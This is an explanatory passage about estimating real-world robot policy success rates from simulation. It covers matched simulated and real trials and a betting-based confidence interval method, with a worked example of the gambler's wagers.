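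Badithela and colleagues tested policies that had learned from demonstrations, but a policy trained in a simulator may succeed there almost every time. Its simulated score would then be nearly constant and couldn't predict which real trials will fail. Testing it in a second simulator, or with randomized physics that makes it fail sometimes, should be more informative.

The pairs also have to represent the situations the robot will face, but here the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. To improve the match, the researchers averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) also found that its estimate of the correlation between simulated and real success rates was more stable when it averaged over 200 simulated starts.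 But that correlation is calculated across whole policies, and a simulator can rank policies well without predicting individual trials.

Matched pairs are sometimes impossible, for example when no one can reproduce the real scene in simulation. The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) doesn't need them, because it uses simulators only to choose bets. For each possible success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rate is wrong. If the rate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The confidence interval therefore excludes every rate against which the gambler reaches 20 units.

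For example, a moderate bet against a success rate of 50% multiplies the money by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. Eight successes in a row bring it to 25.6 times the starting amount, which rules out 50%. If the simulators predict a high success rate, the gambler can bet more, multiplying the money by 1.95 after a success and by 0.05 after a failure, so that five successes in a row are enough. If the prediction is wrong, one failure loses most of the money, and the interval stays wide but valid. The engineer can check the result after every trial and stop at any time.

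In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals averaged about 10% narrower than those of other valid methods with up to 10 real trials, and 32% narrower with up to 30. In two of the physical tests, they had no matching simulator and used a large set of invented score distributions instead. Part of the improvement therefore comes from betting well across many plausible averages and variances, not from simulating the robot's physics.
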